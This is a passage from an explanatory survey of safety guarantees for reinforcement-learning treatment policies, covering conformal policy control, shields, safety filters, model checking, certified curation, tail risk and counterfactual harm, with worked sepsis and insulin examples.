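| 0.11 (safe policy) | 88% | 11% | 1% | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 65% | 6% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 60 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 15.1% |

As the cap loosens, estimated harm rises and then falls, because a moderate cap mostly moves patients to the second dose, which looks dangerous, and a loose cap moves them on to the rare dose, which looks harmless. Standard conformal risk control starts from the most aggressive setting and stops at the first one that passes. With a tolerance of 20%, it would accept the new policy unchanged, because the ten patients who received the rare dose did well. But if the rare dose harmed 20% of patients, the new policy would harm 22%, and ten patients in a row would still go unharmed about 11%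 of the time.

Prinster and colleagues instead start with the most cautious cap and stop before the first one that fails, so every cap up to the chosen one has to pass. In the table, they would choose a cap of 1. The drawback is that they would also stop there if the rare dose were harmless.

Reversing the search is not enough for a proof. Prinster and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three possible cases, two for calibration and one as the test. Whichever case is left for the test, the other two lead the procedure to the setting where the test case does worst, and the average loss is 1.5 times the tolerance. To exclude such behaviour, they need the choice of cap to be stable. Their theorem is

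average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record is swapped for another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 24%, not 20%. The table shows how instability can arise: one more harmed patient on the second dose would push the 19.9% above 20% and halve the cap. A finer grid of caps would soften such jumps. The policy also has to change smoothly with the cap, which the definition ensures, since doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action.

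*Rejection sampling* enforces the cap at deployment. With a cap of 1, the computer draws a dose from the new policy. It always accepts the common dose, but accepts the second dose with probability 0.11/0.30 (37%) and the rare dose with probability 0.01/0.60 (1.7%). If it rejects a dose, it draws again, so no patient receives a rejected dose. Each decision takes about 4.5 draws on average. A user who changes the tolerance needs a new cap but doesn't have to retrain the policy. Seldonian algorithms, by contrast, either return a candidate or reject it, and cannot limit a policy that somebody else has trained.

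This is hard to apply to sepsis because it requires three conditions. The safe policy's actual risk must be within the tolerance. The probabilities of actions under both policies must be known, and they rarely are for clinicians. The mix of situations must also not depend on the policy, but in a sepsis stay each dose changes the patient's condition before the next. A developer could treat the whole stay as a single action, but the likelihood ratios would then multiply over the steps, as importance weights do.

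### The experiments with Conformal Policy Control

The medical experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 health questions. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims, and the program deleted claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. More caution can raise this loss, because deleting a true claim increases the false share of what is left. Prinster and colleagues tested 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data. Their method kept the average false share within every tolerance and retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on the accuracy of those labels. The experiment had no new policy to cap, so it tested only the cautious search.

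The second experiment concerned active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from next. On three datasets of 1,503 to 33,005 records, the program started from 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time. Unusual records were more likely to count as forbidden, and the tolerance for choosing a forbidden record was 20%. The cap held violations to that level while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

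In the biomolecular design experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic test function scored them in place of a laboratory. Some sequences were infeasible, just as some real proteins cannot be produced. The infeasible share soon passed 80% without the cap, but the cap let the user hold it near a chosen level. At tolerances above 60%, the capped version also slightly outperformed the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer tests. A 60% failure rate is tolerable when each failure wastes only one test, but no hospital could accept it. None of the three experiments involved treating a patient or making a series of decisions about the same person.

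### A limit that holds with high probability

Conformal Policy Control limits the loss on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a policy that exceeds the tolerance. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a policy whose risk exceeds a tolerance α with probability at most δ. They consider a system that keeps updating its policy from the data it collects.

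Their method estimates the risk of every candidate policy, then uses a form of bootstrap to gauge the largest underestimate among them. It adds this margin to each estimate and keeps only the candidates still below α. Because the margin covers all the candidates at once, the user can choose any that remain, and the method does not require risk to rise steadily with the cap or any other setting. If none remain, the system falls back on a known safe policy.

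Guo and colleagues also address a gap in the earlier theory. After several updates, computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the records, which is infeasible. Prinster and colleagues instead used an approximation that their theorem does not cover. Guo and colleagues use a different approximation, which had lower variance and bias than ordinary importance weights on a breast cancer task.

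However, the guarantee is asymptotic. The probability of exceeding α falls to δ or below as the number of rounds grows without limit, but the theorem gives no bound for any particular round. It therefore offers the least protection in the first rounds, when a hospital has the fewest records and needs protection most. The theorem for Conformal Policy Control does hold for small samples, but only on average and with its extra stability term.

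The evidence for early rounds is therefore experimental. In the breast cancer task, the system started with 50 records and added 20 per round, with a limit of 4% on missed cancers and δ = 0.1. Over 500 runs, the new method kept risk within the limit about as often as intended, and it did the same in a stock-picking task. A third test, on safety questions for a language model, used a series of models fixed in advance, so it did not involve the feedback between policy and data that the method is designed to handle. Guo and colleagues also repeated the medical question-answering test with 1,000 random splits and δ = 0.2. Prinster and colleagues' search kept more true claims but exceeded the limit on too many individual splits, as one would expect from a guarantee about averages.

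### When the baseline is not safe

All these methods depend on a baseline that is acceptable to begin with. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, explicitly assume that there is a baseline whose actions can always be taken without risk, and they define safety as doing at least as well as that baseline. Their algorithm for search engines learns a new ranking policy from users' clicks and switches to it only when the lower confidence limit on its performance reaches the upper limit for the policy in use. At any given time, the probability of switching to a worse policy is at most 2δ, or 10% with their setting of δ = 0.05. Jagerman and colleagues call the assumption very reasonable because most companies already have a working system. It is reasonable for a search engine, where a poor baseline wastes a little of users' time, but in intensive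 care the existing practice may be injuring patients.

With SPIBB, as in the diabetes experiment, a harmful baseline makes the guarantee true but weak. A poor baseline can also limit improvement. Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline's quality in randomly generated environments with 50 states. When the baseline was only slightly better than random choice, ordinary reinforcement learning beat SPIBB on small datasets and was safer in its worst runs. Only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst runs when the baseline was close to optimal. Copying current practice is therefore most useful where that practice is already good.

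Conformal Policy Control sets an absolute limit, so a harmful baseline can break its central assumption. When this happens, the user can see it, because the search fails at its first step. With a tolerance of 11%, the safe policy in the table fails at 12.2%. The search ends there and the algorithm falls back on that same policy, even though always giving the common dose would pass at about 10.1%. Prinster and colleagues note that a user who knows little can set α loosely enough that any reasonable baseline qualifies. The theorem then applies, but the user has accepted more harm.

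Before relying on any of these methods, a hospital should therefore test the baseline against an absolute limit. This takes far less data than testing a new policy, because the records come from the baseline and need no importance weights. With 121 of 1,000 patients harmed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of 16.0% on the harm rate, which qualifies the baseline for a tolerance of 20% but not 15%.

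Safety is harder to guarantee when doctors disagree about treatment. If half of a hospital's doctors follow the liberal fluid strategy for sepsis and half the restrictive one, the behaviour policy learned from their records is a blend that neither group would defend. A new policy could be no worse than this blend and still be worse than the better strategy. A developer could treat the two strategies as separate baselines, divide δ between them, and require the new policy to pass against both. That works only if the two groups agree on what counts as harm. If one group worries mainly about fluid in the lungs and the other about failing kidneys, they need a separate limit for each harm, and a policy that satisfies both limits may not exist. If the records cannot settle which strategy is safer, a randomised trial has to establish a baseline before any algorithm can use it.

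## How can unsafe actions be blocked or ruled out by proof?

The methods described so far limit an average over trajectories, and a policy can keep a good average while sometimes taking a dangerous action. Another family of methods checks each action separately. The developer supplies a model of how the environment responds to actions and a list of states to avoid. A program calculates which actions are too likely to lead to those states, and a component called a *shield* prevents the learned policy from taking them.

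### How a shield works

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one:

1. Model the environment as a Markov decision process. The model can leave out everything that has no bearing on safety, which often makes it much smaller.
2. Mark the unsafe states.
3. For every action in every state, compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps, supposing that the safest available actions follow.
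4. Block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold ε.

In this example, a patient is either stable or has low blood pressure, and organ failure is the unsafe state. The policy can wait or treat in each four-hour block. The numbers are invented.

| State | Action | Next: stable | Next: low pressure | Next: organ failure | Risk over two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Wait | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
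| Stable | Treat | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Low pressure | Wait | 30% | 50% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Low pressure | Treat | 70% | 25% | 5% | 6.25% |

The last column is calculated by working backwards. With one block left, the lowest possible risk is 0% for a stable patient (by waiting) and 5% for a patient with low pressure (by treating). With two blocks left, waiting at low pressure carries an immediate risk of 20%, plus a 50% chance of remaining at low pressure and then facing the 5% risk, for a total of 20% + 50% × 5% = 22.5%. Treating at low pressure carries a total risk of 5% + 25% × 5% = 6.25%. With ε = 10%, the shield prevents waiting at low pressure and allows the other three choices.

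With ε = 5%, both actions at low pressure would fail the requirement, so no shield would exist. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical solution is to relax the requirement. The threshold therefore can't be stricter than the available treatments allow.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with shields on a diabetes testbed. A shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with large insulin doses, which caused low glucose. That triggered a recommendation to eat, and glucose rose again. A shield that predicted the consequences of each action did better in most settings.

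Even with look-ahead, the threshold does not limit the risk of a whole trajectory. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with one action that leads to a bad state 10% of the time and another that never does. With ε = 10%, the shield allows the risky action at every step, because the policy could still choose the safe one from then on. A policy that takes the risky action four times has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of reaching a bad state. A shield could also account for the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative.

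### Hard and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantee in the example is probabilistic. A hard guarantee covers every case in the model, however unlikely. To get one, the developer ignores the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that can pick any outcome the model allows. The algorithm marks a state as dangerous if every action there could lead to an unsafe state. It then also marks states where every action could lead to an unsafe or dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no more.

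In the example, low pressure is dangerous because both actions can end in organ failure. This makes the stable state dangerous too, since waiting can lead to low pressure and treating can lead directly to organ failure, so no state has a safe action. Patients can deteriorate under any treatment, so hard guarantees about their outcomes are rarely possible. Hard guarantees about equipment are much easier. For instance, a manufacturer can build a pump that never exceeds a maximum rate.

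*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that give hard safety guarantees during both training and use. Some replace an unsafe action with a safe one, some change it to the nearest safe action, and some let the policy choose only among safe actions. All rely on a check that may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

Such a check requires what Krasowski and colleagues call a *conformant* model, which may be much simpler than reality but must include everything the real system could do that matters for safety. On two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone, all the methods they tested were safe, and simply replacing unsafe actions performed best on average. Developers often also weaken the safety requirement by not counting unavoidable violations that others cause, so an autonomous car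 can pass the check and still be in a collision.

### Safety filters for physical systems

For robots and vehicles, the usual tool is a *safety filter*, which changes a command just enough to keep the system in a safe region. Engineers describe the region with a function h that is positive inside and zero at the edge, such as the distance to an obstacle. A common rule, the *control barrier function* condition, limits how fast the system may approach the edge:

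h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state), with α between 0 and 1.

If a drone is 2 m from a wall and α = 0.25, it must be at least 1.5 m away at the next step. Since h can shrink by at most the fraction α at each step, it never falls below zero. Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the original. When a command affects position only after several steps, as thrust does, engineers use a chain of such conditions.

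The filter has to predict the next state, so it needs to know the dynamics. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the dynamics change without warning. A simulated drone had to fly between obstacles from 26 starting points, with an unknown load and a wind that kept reversing. A filter with a fixed model stayed safe in 46% of the runs and never reached the goal. Another filter, designed for the worst case, was safe in every run, but only because it sent the drone out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. A real drone using the fixed-model filter in wind from a fan crossed the safety line in six of eight flights.

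AL-Sunni and colleagues' own filter keeps a bank of candidate models, 11,341 in the simulation. It compares each model's predictions with the drone's last few movements and applies the condition to the model that fits best, or to all models that fit nearly as well. It succeeded from all 26 starting points and stayed safe in all eight real flights.

Its proof, too, holds only if the bank contains a model at least as pessimistic about safety as the true dynamics, the filter retains that model, and some permitted command satisfies the condition. If no permitted command does, the software sends the unfiltered command. This happened before every collision that AL-Sunni and colleagues observed with three rival adaptive filters.

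A program can also learn the dynamics from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a statistical model whose predictions include uncertainty estimates. The learned policy may act only if the model predicts, with high probability, that a simple backup controller could then return the system to a region where that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The developer must supply the controller and the region.

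In all ten test tasks, the shielded system was perfectly safe by the end of training, though violations occurred early, before the model was accurate. The small risks allowed at each step add up. In the hardest task, a hopping robot, allowing a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps guaranteed only a 90% probability of staying safe throughout. The shield also intervened at every step of that task, so the learned policy never acted. The requirement is even harder to meet for sepsis, because no known treatment reliably returns a patient to a region of guaranteed safety.

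### Learning a shield from records

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a sick patient from first principles, so a medical shield has to rely on estimates. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn a shield from a fixed dataset and allow for errors in the estimates. They use Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin around each estimated probability:

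margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2n ).

Here n is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the data, and δ_T is the total failure probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities lie within their margins simultaneously. The algorithm computes each action's risk under the most harmful probabilities that the margins allow. If this risk is within the threshold, the action's true risk is too, provided that the safest actions follow.

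The example above has 11 possible transitions. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 records of treating at low pressure, the worst-case risk of treating is 12.7%, about double the estimated 6.25%, so treating fails a 10% threshold. Treating would pass only with about 3,000 records of that one action in that one state.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy wherever records are few, even if the baseline is harmful there. Their method first removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. It then runs SPIBB on the result, so the original baseline no longer has to be safe.

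In exchange, the method needs a list of the unsafe states and the target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Every state must also have at least one action that the shield allows. The shield does not account for risks already taken, so a policy can still exceed the threshold by repeating allowed risks.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four test problems. With little data, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest problem, a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the unshielded average at every dataset size. In a problem about crossing a frozen lake, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods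 performed similarly.

The theorem probably does not explain the results obtained with little data. The lake problem has up to 768 possible transitions, so with δ = 0.1 and ten records of an action, the margin on each probability is about 0.7. Few actions can then pass the 20% threshold that Galesloot and colleagues set. Where none passes, their program allows the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others close to it, which is sensible but has no guarantee.

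### Checking a finished policy

*Model checking* examines a finished policy before it runs, whereas a shield intervenes while it runs. Because the policy fixes the action in every state, the only uncertainty left in the model is chance, and a program can compute the exact probability of a specified course of events. It can also find the highest and lowest probability that any policy could achieve.

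*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates this with a small model. The first treatment cures 30% of patients at once and leaves the rest in a second state, from which 80% survive. With the alternative, 40% reach that second state and the others die. Survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% with the first treatment and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% with the alternative, so every policy in this model has a survival rate within that range.

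Gross then used the tool COOL-MC on ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patient records with the AI Clinician's data processing. The benchmark has 717 states and 25 dose combinations, and its builders had to invent dynamics where the records had none. COOL-MC labelled states by their clinical values, such as "low pressure" for an average blood pressure in the lowest quarter.

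| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Ever having low pressure, at the lowest any policy can achieve | 52.7% |
| Ever having severe organ dysfunction, at the lowest any policy can achieve | 44.3% |
| Survival under the trained policy | 87.5% |
| Trained policy gives maximum fluid without vasopressors at some point | 54.1% |
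| Trained policy gives the maximum of both at some point | 10.3% |

The trained policy's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Gross first trained the policy to copy the optimal one computed by the model checker, then used a shield during further training to replace every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

A separate analysis of the policy's inputs revealed a possible problem that the survival figure did not show. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue from the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that this could fail outside the model.

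The tool could also check for untreated low blood pressure, the hazard that Festor and colleagues identified for the AI Clinician. Gross mentions querying the probability that the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report the result.

The 87.5% is exact for the model, but the probabilities of the model's 112,821 transitions are estimates. Even if each of the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions had records for all 18 four-hour blocks, there would be about 17 records per combination of state and action on average. Galesloot and colleagues' formula with δ = 0.1 would then give a margin of about 0.65 on each probability. A worst-case calculation with margins that wide would be almost uninformative about real patients.

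### Searching where the proof is weak

Many policies respond to continuous measurements and have too many states to check exactly. The developer instead groups similar states into a smaller model, called an *abstraction*, and checks that. If the policy's failures do not appear in the abstraction, the check will miss them.

When verification finds no violations, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, turn to *falsification*, a search for counterexamples. Their program runs the policy in a simulator, starting from the states with the highest estimated risk. At each step it estimates how well the original data cover the situation. If they cover it well, the program alters the state to push the policy into less familiar situations. It records a violation when a learned estimate of risk passes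 a threshold.

One of their three tasks was insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes over 24 hours. The policy had to keep glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL, with a reading every ten minutes. The abstraction matched the policy's dose in only 37% of its states, so a proof about the abstraction would largely not have applied to the policy.

The model checker found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. The search found 94 and 86 in the other two tasks, which involved steering around obstacles. For insulin, a rival search method found the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to situations already in the data. Le and colleagues regard distance from the data as a sign of new kinds of failure, but it can also indicate a combination of measurements that no real patient could have. The counts don't separate the two.

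Le and colleagues then added a shield in the steering tasks. The model checker now found no violations, but the search still found 63 and 57 violations. The shield had removed only about a third of the violations, so anyone relying on the checker alone would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem. They did not test a shield for insulin because an effective one is hard to train when low blood sugar can result from a series of doses whose effects appear later.

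### The proof is about the model

All these proofs share a limit noted by Könighofer and colleagues, which is that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. An error in the model can therefore harm the patient. Suppose the table at the start of this section pools all patients, but treatment is riskier for those with failing hearts. At low pressure, it leads to organ failure in 30% of them instead of 5%, and to a stable state in only 45%. Their risk over two blocks is then 35% if the policy treats and 30% if it waits. Because the shield uses the pooled figures, it still blocks waiting and forces the more dangerous choice on all these patients, even though every step of the proof is correct.

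Wider margins of the kind that Galesloot and colleagues use would not reliably help, because they allow for chance error in the pooled probabilities, and the error here comes from leaving heart function out of the model.

An incomplete list of unsafe states causes similar harm. If the list includes organ failure but not fluid in the lungs, the shield can block a cautious dose and allow one that fills the lungs with fluid. Deciding which states belong on the list requires clinical judgement, which model checking cannot replace.

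A good reply to this objection is that people can at least inspect and correct an explicit model. A cardiologist who reads the table can say that 5% is wrong for patients with failing hearts. The developer can then add heart function to the states and recompute the shield without retraining the policy. Nobody could point to a single line in a neural network that contains a similar mistake. When a model checker finds a violation, it can also return the sequence of states that leads to it, which gives a clinician something concrete to dispute.

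The reply is strongest for the list of unsafe states, which may fit on a page. It is weaker for the probabilities, since nobody can read 112,821 transitions and judge whether each is plausible. Each ICU-Sepsis state is a cluster of patients described by 47 averaged features, so a doctor may not recognise the kind of patient it represents. A smaller model is easier to review, but it groups more patients who respond differently to the same dose.

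## What does a valid guarantee say about rare disasters and individual patients?

Suppose that every assumption behind a guarantee holds, so the data represent future patients, the weights are right, and the harm score measures what people care about. Most of the guarantees described so far still limit only an average over patients. A policy can satisfy such a guarantee and still cause rare disasters or choose treatments that kill some of the people who receive them.

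### How to read δ and α

A policy learned from data has some harm rate R, and other data would have led to a policy with a different R. Some guarantees limit R with high probability, and others limit its average:

Pr( R ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ, or E[R] ≤ α.

If 100 hospitals each learn a policy from their own data, with α = 10% and δ = 5%, the high-probability guarantee means that about 95 of the policies harm at most 10% of patients. The other five can be arbitrarily bad, and if they harmed everyone, the average harm could reach 14.5%. The average guarantee would allow 80 harmless policies and 20 that each harm half of their patients. So neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. A strict enough average guarantee does imply a high-probability one, because if the share of patients harmed averages at most 0.5% across hospitals, it can exceed 10% in at most 5% of them.

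δ is not a patient's chance of harm in any of these hospitals. That chance may be as high as 10% where the procedure succeeded, and it may be 40% or any other value where the procedure failed. A failure also exposes every patient treated under the bad policy to the higher risk until someone notices.

The chance of a failure grows as a hospital keeps updating its policy. If each update uses fresh data and has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in twenty updates, or five years of quarterly updates, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing δ equally among the updates, at 0.0025 each, keeps the total within 5%. But with Hoeffding's inequality, each update needs twice as much data for the same margin, because ln(1/δ) doubles.

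### Certified Safety Curation

A guarantee can be correct and still apply to something other than the policy. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider a developer who has recorded trajectories but cannot write down a cost for every step. People can still compare two short clips and say which looks safer, and they can judge whether a whole trajectory exceeded a cost budget. The method uses both kinds of judgement:

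1. From the comparisons, a program learns a safety value for each state. It scores each trajectory by the average value of its states.
2. Someone draws 200 trajectories at random and answers one yes-or-no question about each: did its total cost exceed the budget? If so, the trajectory counts as unsafe.
3. The program takes the best-scoring 15% of all trajectories and tests whether at most a share α of them are unsafe. If they pass, it tests a larger selection, and so on up to the best 70%. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.
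4. A new policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories, a technique called behaviour cloning.

If even the smallest selection fails, the program issues no certificate. It returns a cautiously chosen selection and labels it uncertified.

Haroon and Fleming mostly used α = 25% and δ = 10%. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the best-scoring 15%. If a quarter of that selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be just under 10%, so the selection passes with four and fails with five. The program can test repeatedly without dividing δ among the tests, because to certify a selection that is too unsafe, it must first pass the smallest such selection on its list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

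The certificate covers the training set, and a policy trained on safe data can still be unsafe. For a simulated swimming robot, the program did not certify the selection it returned, although only 14.5% of it was unsafe, well within the 25% limit. The policy trained on that selection had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even when Haroon and Fleming trained policies only on trajectories known to be safe, the average cost exceeded the budget on three of fifteen tasks. Small errors in imitation can take a policy into situations that the safe trajectories never reached.

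The certificate also limits a joint probability:

Pr( the program issues a certificate and the selection is too unsafe ) ≤ δ.

Someone who holds a certificate instead wants to know how often certificates are wrong. Haroon and Fleming measured both quantities by repeating the labelling step thousands of times for each task. The table shows five of their tasks.

| Task | How often the program issued a certificate | Share of certificates that were wrong |
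|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | under 1% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

The theorem holds in every row. For PointGoal2, every certificate was wrong, but the program issued certificates so rarely that the probability of issuing a wrong one stayed at about 5%. In general, the share of wrong certificates can be as high as δ divided by the chance of issuing one, so if a procedure issues certificates a quarter of the time, up to 40% of them can be wrong. Haroon and Fleming estimate this ceiling from the same 200 labels. Their estimate was high enough in all 24 test cases where certificates were reasonably common, but in only one of the 16 where they were rare.

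In the fifteen simulated tasks, robots had to keep to a speed limit or navigate around hazards. The trained policies kept their average cost within the budget on twelve tasks. Training on all the truly safe trajectories also succeeded on twelve, but it needs a label for every trajectory. Three established methods that use the cost of every step succeeded on five, four and two. This is a good practical result, but the program issued certificates on only four tasks, so most of the successes were uncertified. It almost never issued a certificate with α = 10% and never did with α = 5%. The comparisons came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people.

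Many individual episodes went over the budget even when the average stayed within it. Haroon and Fleming put the upper limit on the share of episodes over budget at 22% across all fifteen tasks, and at 24% for the policies trained only on safe trajectories. The 22% figure includes three tasks where the average was also over budget, but on four tasks where the average was within budget, the upper limit was between 25% and 32%. In one of these four, a car navigating around hazards, the average cost was 19 against a budget of 25.

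Haroon and Fleming also ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes, and on ten of the fifteen tasks they could prove that its average cost was within the budget. This certificate does cover the policy, but a hospital that wanted one for a dosing policy would first have to treat patients with that policy.

### Limits on tail risk

One way to control bad outcomes is a *chance constraint*, which limits how often the cost C exceeds a level c:

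Pr( C > c ) ≤ α.

It puts no limit on how far above c the cost can go. A stricter alternative limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost among the worst-off patients, such as the worst-off 5%. If that average is at most d and costs can't be negative, then at most 5% of patients can have a cost above d, and at most 0.5% can have a cost above ten times d. A very small group can still have costs far higher than that.

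In the earlier example of low blood pressure, five patients in 100 had it for all 18 four-hour blocks of their stay and the rest had none, an average of 0.9 blocks per patient. Another policy could have the same average if 90 patients had one block each. Both policies would meet the same limit on the average, and both would satisfy a chance constraint that allows 5% of patients to have more than one block. But the CVaR of the worst-off 5% is 18 blocks under the first policy and one under the second.

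*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) cites many algorithms that constrain the variance, a quantile or the CVaR of the return. A guarantee on CVaR needs a margin for sampling error, so lowering the estimated CVaR is not enough. A full statement might be "With 95% confidence, the worst-off 5% of patients average at most four blocks." The 95% accounts for chance in which data were collected, while the 5% is a share of patients.

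Using the CVaR also requires more data, because in a sample of 1,000 patients, the CVaR of the worst-off 5% depends on only 50 of them. Very rare disasters still have little effect on the CVaR. Suppose that C is 1 for a patient whom the policy kills and 0 for everyone else, and that the policy kills one patient in 1,000. Those deaths add 0.001 to the average and only 0.02 to the CVaR. The designer could use the worst-off 0.1% instead, but then the measure would depend on a single patient in the sample. Proving that a rare failure is rare takes a very large number of cases, whichever measure the designer chooses.

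### How many patients can a helpful treatment kill?

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 60% of patients survive without a treatment and 70% survive with it. Some patients may still die because of the treatment. To see how many, divide them into four groups according to what would happen to them in each case:

- *a* survive either way.
- *b* survive only with the treatment, so it saves them.
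- *h* survive only without the treatment, so it kills them.
- *d* die either way.

The trial shows that a + h = 60% and a + b = 70%. Subtracting the first from the second gives b − h = 10%, so the treatment saves ten more patients in every 100 than it kills. The trial also shows that 30% die with the treatment, so h + d = 30%. The data are therefore consistent with any h from 0 to 30%.

| | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
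|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way (a) | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Saved by the treatment (b) | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Killed by the treatment (h) | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Die either way (d) | 30% | 12% | 0% |

All three columns produce the same trial results. A larger trial would not help, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In general, if p₀ is the survival rate without the treatment and p₁ the rate with it, h lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

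This kind of harm is *counterfactual*, meaning that the patient does worse than the same patient would have done under the alternative. A constraint on average survival does not limit it. A policy of giving everyone this treatment improves survival by ten points but may kill 30% of patients.

### Methods that limit counterfactual harm

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a method for limiting the chance that a new patient gets the treatment and does worse because of it. The method is for a single decision with two possible outcomes, such as survival and death.

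Since nobody can observe counterfactual harm, the method counts possible victims in a trial. A treated patient who died might have lived without the treatment, and an untreated patient who survived might have died with it. For each type of patient, the method uses the arm of the trial in which it expects fewer possible victims, which corresponds to taking the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. It then ranks patients by the estimated gain in survival divided by the largest possible harm rate. A new patient with a positive estimated gain gets the treatment if

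(possible victims ranked at least as high + 1) / (calibration patients + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 10%, at most nine possible victims may rank as high as the new patient or higher.

The guarantee holds for samples of any size if the data come from a randomised trial with known treatment probabilities and the new patient comes from the same population. Errors in the survival estimates make the policy less useful but not less safe. With ordinary clinical records, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if clinicians based their decisions on recorded information alone and the analyst has a correct model of either those decisions or the outcomes.

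This guarantee is an average over both the trial data and the new patient. It is also joint, because α limits the share of all patients who are both treated and harmed. As Jin and Egami note, a policy that treats a random 2.5% of patients therefore meets a limit of 2.5% even if the treatment harms everyone who receives it.

In simulations with the worst possible relation between the two outcomes, the method kept harm at the 10% limit, while three other methods exceeded it. Jin and Egami also applied it to an experiment in which a chatbot tried to argue people out of a conspiracy theory. Harm here means that someone keeps a belief they would have lost after a neutral conversation. The limit was 2.5%, and the test group had 667 people.

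| | Treat everyone | Conformal policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 667 | 605 |
| Estimated upper limit on harm | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Share with weak or no belief afterwards | 27.4% | 25.4% |

The method met the limit while treating 91% of people. But both harm figures are estimates of the worst case, so treating everyone might not have harmed more than 2.5%. Each figure also has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is large compared with the difference between them.

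Li and colleagues penalise harm in sequences of decisions. At each step they estimate the probability that an action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have, multiply it by a penalty β, and subtract the result from the recorded outcome. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the total of these adjusted outcomes. The penalty discourages harm but does not cap it. Their theorem limits how far the learned policy's harm can be from that of the best policy under the same penalty, but the best policy may itself do a lot of harm.

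To estimate the probability of harm, they assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and that a known formula, a *copula*, links the two potential outcomes. With the usual normal version,

harm rate = Φ( (r₀ − r₁)/σ ), where σ² = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r₀ and r₁ are the average outcomes under the reference action and the new one, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. The data contain no information about ρ, so the user has to choose it. If the new action raises the average outcome by one point and both standard deviations are two points, the harm rate is 36% for ρ = 0, 13% for ρ = 0.9 and zero for ρ = 1.

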